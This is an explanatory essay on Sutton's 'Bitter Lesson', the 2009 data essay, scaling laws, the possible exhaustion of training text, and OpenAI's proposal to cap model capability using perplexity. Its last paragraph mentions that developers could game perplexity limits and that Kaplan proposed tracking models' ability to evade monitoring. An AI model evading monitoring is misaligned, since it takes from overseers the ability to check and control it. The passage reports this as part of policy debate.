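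Brooks also gave the example of a network trained for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error, he wrote, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting. Researchers could collect and label enough pictures to teach a network the same thing, but Brooks considered that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly.

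Brooks also challenged the premise of cheap computation. He reported that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. At that rate, computation per chip would grow by about 40% in ten years, far less than Sutton's factor of a hundred. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Sutton was concerned with the cost of computation and a laboratory can buy more chips. But Brooks argued that only very large companies could afford to do so.

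### How it compares with the 2009 essay

Sutton mentioned neither the 2009 essay nor Banko and Brill's experiment. When Sequoia Capital asked what had led him to write in 2019, he credited decades of experience, especially with AI built on hand-written symbols and rules. He said that at least a year earlier he had written versions of the essay and given a talk on the theme. The two essays are similar, but there is no sign in this evidence that one influenced the other.

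The two essays are most alike in treating the world as too complicated for a designer to summarise. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* says that new words and usages appear every day, so nobody can reduce language to combinations of "a few abstract primitives". Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. Both recommend methods that capture this complexity without a person having to describe it.

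Both also use speech recognition as evidence, but they explain its success differently. Halevy and colleagues stressed the ready supply of captioned broadcasts, while Sutton stressed that the statistical systems did more computation. The history of speech recognition cannot show which explanation is right, because the later systems used more data and more computation.

The essays differ most on which resources are plentiful and which are scarce. For Halevy and colleagues, text was plentiful, skilled annotators' time was scarce, and computation was something to limit. They liked counting words partly because training time grows only in proportion to the data and many machines can share the work. Sutton assumed that computation would become plentiful and asked which methods could use it. His answer was search and learning, and search has no counterpart in the 2009 essay.

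Sutton also disagrees with Halevy and colleagues about human concepts. They advised researchers to trust the words that language already has, while he wanted programs that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Two Go programs illustrate the difference. AlphaGo learned at first from records of human games, the kind of existing data that the 2009 essay recommends. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned entirely from self-play and became the stronger player. But Patel has pointed out that AlphaZero also used much more computation, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping the human examples.

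### Do language models apply the lesson or break it?

Large language models learn from a huge amount of human writing and use a huge amount of computation, so they fit the 2009 essay easily. It is harder to say whether they fit Sutton's. Patel told him in the 2025 interview that people had used "The Bitter Lesson" to justify scaling these models up. Sutton agreed that they were a way of using massive computation, but said they were "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

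The wording of the 2019 essay supports both readings. Sutton mainly objects to researchers building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, and the designers of a language model build in very little grammar. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argued that this leaves out the knowledge in the training text. A program can generate as many games of chess or Go as needed, all equally reliable, whereas people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers concluded that language models work because of the scale of human data and not just computation.

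Some of Sutton's own examples also rely on human data. Speech recognisers learned from recordings of people, and he counted their "learning on huge training sets" as evidence for his argument. If human data disqualify a language model, they should disqualify speech recognition too, which would leave only the games as clear examples.

Sutton also had an objection that applies wherever the data come from. He told Patel that a learner needs a goal, because without one no action is better than another. A chess program's judgements can be tested against the result of the game. A language model learns what a person would say, and in Sutton's view nothing in an ordinary conversation shows whether it has said the right thing. Patel suggested that predicting the next token and correcting the error was already a test against reality. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say,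 not what the world will do in response.

Patel then asked about models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning gave them the goal of solving problems. Sutton accepted that they could have a goal there, but he thought mathematics was closer to planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world a program has to learn the consequences of its actions. He also granted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", and speculated that people become locked into the approach. AlphaGo is an awkward example for him because it started from human games and reached superhuman strength, and its makers still moved on to AlphaZero.

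Patel made this point in his reply of October 2025, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He first restated Sutton's case in terms of computation, arguably more clearly than Sutton had. In this version, most of the computation used for a language model goes into running it after training, when it learns nothing, so the model makes poor use of the resource that matters most.

Patel answered that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. He borrowed the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of fossil fuel to the text used in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. The supply is limited, but Patel thought that an economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. A program that chose at random from 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷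 attempts, so it would in effect never receive a reward. A model that has learned to imitate human writing already gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those.

This is a strong argument for imitation as a first step. Patel's further claim, that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, is less convincing. In reinforcement learning an action changes what happens next, but during pretraining the text continues the same way whatever the model guesses. Sutton had made the same point in the interview.

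Andrew Trask used Sutton's own standard against him in OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*. He argued that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, because a program that discarded the knowledge accumulated through evolution and culture would have to work it out again. Sutton could reply that the saving matters less as computation gets cheaper, but the strength of that reply depends on how quickly the price falls.

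Patel conceded that current models need far too many examples, depend on a limited supply of human data and cannot keep learning on the job. He still expected language models to reach artificial general intelligence first, but thought the systems those models then built would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

### Synthetic data and learning after release

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He co-founded the laboratory, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He said they allowed an enormous increase in the use of computation, but the finite amount of data on the internet would eventually limit them.

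One proposed way around this limit is to use computation to generate synthetic data for programs to learn from. Sutton called this "a big mistake". He and Javed rely on their big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. A simulator is a small program, so it leaves out nearly everything, including the wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking. Halevy and colleagues had hoped that a billion or so examples would nearly cover what many tasks require. In Sutton and Javed's view, no fixed collection of examples could come close to covering the world as a whole.

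Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echo, like a bat, a company would first need experts who knew what the right data looked like. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems largely in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had probably had to compare the simulator with real roads and correct it several times. He wanted the agent to build its own simulator from experience and fix it when its predictions failed.

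The objection is much weaker where people can state the rules completely. AlphaZero's games were also computer-generated data, and they were useful for training because the rules of Go completely describe the environment in which it played. Sutton made the same exception for mathematics, where proof-checking software such as Lean can determine what follows from each step.

The two founders were more accommodating about pretraining than Sutton had sounded a year earlier. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining as long as the model kept learning afterwards. This is close to Patel's position, but there is still disagreement about whether today's models can be the starting point. Patel thought fairly simple additions might let them keep learning, while Javed expected to have to train a new model from scratch.

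The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned earlier. Javed said that the coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in large batches, but that doesn't help someone who wants to teach a personal copy something specific. Sutton's remedy gives each weight in the network its own learned rate of change, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that the network started with.

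Oak Lab is meant to put these ideas into practice, but they remain unproven at scale. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said he could not show large examples of his proposed design, mainly because researchers did not yet have reliable continual learning (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech). On whether something else would replace language models, he said, "We just have to see".

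## What forecasts of AI progress took from these arguments

The clearest documented link between the 2009 essay and forecasts of AI progress is Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. He called GPT-3 the latest version of "the unreasonable effectiveness of data" and cited Banko and Brill, Brants and colleagues, and Koehn and Knowles as earlier examples of learning curves crossing.

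The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent given enough size, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model). Branwen had expected improvement to slow by about 100 billion parameters, making further growth hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and performance still improved at the rate that smaller models had suggested. He concluded that models with trillions of parameters were worth building and that the money to build them was available, since GPT-3 had cost only about $5 million to train.

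The argument from scale relies on the fact that nobody has reached the limit yet. If a curve of performance against scale is still straight at its last point, the limit lies beyond that point, but the curve doesn't show how far.

### From a slogan to a rate

A forecast also needs an estimate of how much performance improves with more data. In the 2009 essay, Halevy and colleagues did not estimate how much ten times more data would improve a translation. Banko and Brill had measured how more data improved a program's ability to choose the right word from a few easily confused pairs.

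Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured it more widely in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), and cited Banko and Brill as an early example. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, they found that error followed a power law:

error ≈ a × (amount of data)^−b

Each doubling of the data removed a constant fraction of the error, between about 5% and 22% depending on the task, because the exponent b ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

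Jared Kaplan and colleagues extended this to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which also cites Banko and Brill. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most new compute on larger models. By their formulas, 100 times the compute should go towards about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. They noticed that this advice would eventually fail, because somewhere around a trillion parameters the model would have too little data to reach the predicted loss.

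Branwen used a formula of this kind to calculate a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and to forecast a loss of 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute. He also thought GPT-3's loss was half of GPT-2's, which he put at 3.3, but that figure uses base-2 logarithms and the formula uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3's was only a quarter lower. The correction makes GPT-3's new abilities more surprising, since they came with a smaller improvement in prediction than he believed.

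In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

- **L** is the loss, averaged over tokens.
- **1.69** is the part that no model can remove, because people's next words are never fully predictable.
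- **N** is the number of parameters, and the term containing it is the penalty for a model of limited size.
- **D** is the number of training tokens, and its term is the penalty for limited data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the data multiplies the last term, the data penalty, by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82. That reduces the penalty from 0.163 to 0.134 and lowers the total loss by 0.029, or 1.5%. The next doubling would lower the loss by only 0.024, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times the data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the fit when they tried to reproduce it in 2024, and with their corrected numbers the first doubling lowers the loss by only about 0.017.

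The best balance between parameters and data follows from two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. Hoffmann and colleagues' results also imply about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is compute, then:

C ≈ 6 × N × D and D ≈ 20 × N, so C ≈ 120 × N²

Because the data must stay at 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so 100 times the compute allows a model 10 times as large, trained on 10 times the data. Scaling up Chinchilla by this much would give 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. Data had again become as important as model size. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

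Developers have since trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and nearly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, was trained on 400 tokens for each parameter in use. A ratio of 20 minimises the cost of training a model, but not the cost of running it. A company that expects millions of users saves money by training a smaller model on more data, because each answer then costs less to produce.

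### Two forecasts

In her biological anchors report (2020) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumed that a transformative model would need roughly ten times as many. She converted this into a number of parameters, estimated the computation needed to train a model of that size, and compared the cost with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Her alternative anchors included the computation in a human childhood and in the whole of evolution.

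Cotra's data requirement came partly from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, which connects her report at least indirectly to Banko and Brill. She assumed that data must grow with roughly the 0.8th power of the parameters, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. An example might last a second, as in predicting a word, or much longer if nobody can judge an action until its results are known. Her calculation included the cost of processing the examples but did not limit how many were available.

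Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040. One reason to think the original date was too late is that she assumed better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated that it halved about every eight months for language models. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed about fivefold, and halving every eight months cuts it about 500-fold.

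The second forecast is based on test scores rather than on brains or parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index and extends the line through past scores to get what it calls a naive forecast. The projection has no term for data. It assumes that whatever produced past gains, including new text, will keep producing them at the same pace.

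According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, so extending the earlier line would have predicted only about half of the later gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked their predictions against later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

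*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* does not mention the 2009 essay, Banko and Brill, or Sutton. Like them, it relies more on a measured trend than on a theory, but this resemblance is not evidence of influence.

### Whether the text will run out

In 2020 Branwen wrote that pretraining "might require more text than exists", which was one of his reasons for doubt. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI expected developers to exhaust high-quality text by 2026. Two years later they estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. They had found that filtered web pages work about as well as books and edited articles, and that developers can usefully train a model on the same text several times.

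At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run with about 46,000 times the compute of Chinchilla's. The compute that a fixed stock of text can support is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per parameter, so at DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400, the text would run out at a twentieth of that compute. Training small models for longer therefore brings the limit much closer.

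Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument famous by comparing data to fossil fuel, a comparison Patel borrowed. In a conference talk in December 2024, Sutskever said that compute keeps growing while there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining as researchers knew it would end.

Synthetic data are one possible replacement for human text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models is trained on the output of the previous one, the models lose rare cases first and then deteriorate generally. Banko and Brill had similarly found in 2001 that labels from their own classifiers eventually reduced accuracy. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this deterioration does not occur if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. This makes synthetic data safer to use, but doesn't show that they are as valuable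 as new human writing.

Reinforcement learning is a better substitute for human text where a program can check the result, because the model can then learn from its own attempts. Epoch AI linked the acceleration in AI progress to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Progress sped up on three of the four measures, which mostly cover mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

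The newest evidence concerns pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for every other token in a test text, and averages the results. Log-perplexity is the same as loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

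Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka took the chart as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau. The chart is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of text has already stopped progress.

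The chart is weaker evidence about text in general, because the test consisted of code from OpenAI's own codebase. A developer can make a model better at predicting code by including more code in its training data. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI also acknowledged that the test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be a measurement artefact. The same post notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly equal scores although almost three years separated them. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Sutskever was therefore roughly right about what OpenAI did in 2025, but wrong if he meant that pretraining could bring little further improvement.

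### Whether better prediction means greater capability

Forecasts from scaling laws also assume that a lower loss brings useful abilities. Branwen defended this assumption by describing what a model must learn to predict English one character at a time. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and knowing how common each letter is lowers that to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words go together lowers it below 3. People reach about 0.7. The remaining gap consists of rare, hard cases, such as whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Always picking the right pronoun for "Janelle" instead of guessing lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference.

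If this is right, small reductions in loss can bring large gains in understanding, but we cannot tell from the loss alone what those gains will be. Branwen asked what GPT-3's successors would learn from the next reduction and answered, "I don't know." The post *larger language models may disappoint you* set out the enthusiasts' argument to dispute it. It accepted that language models might one day form part of a general intelligence but expressed doubt that they would become one just by growing.

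In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. OpenAI reported values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, though he said he did not know what those capabilities would be.

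Models would take just over three years to go from 0.76 to 0.69 at the pace that held until early 2026, but only five to six months at the pace since then. The faster pace is based on less than a year of results.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

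The reply came from Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. As the basis for a limit it has a serious gap, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these examples for OpenAI's models:

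| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

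These figures refute the idea that loss determines capability, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that a better predictor is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. A proper test would compare several pretrained models after the same reinforcement learning, which none of these comparisons does.

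Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 80. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and another's splits it into 120, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. The second figure is past Pachocki's window, although the model is no better. Davidmanheim raised this because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this particular problem, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was easy.

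Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thought most other measures were even easier to manipulate. Kaplan's remaining concern was that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. According to oaoage, he proposed instead to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.
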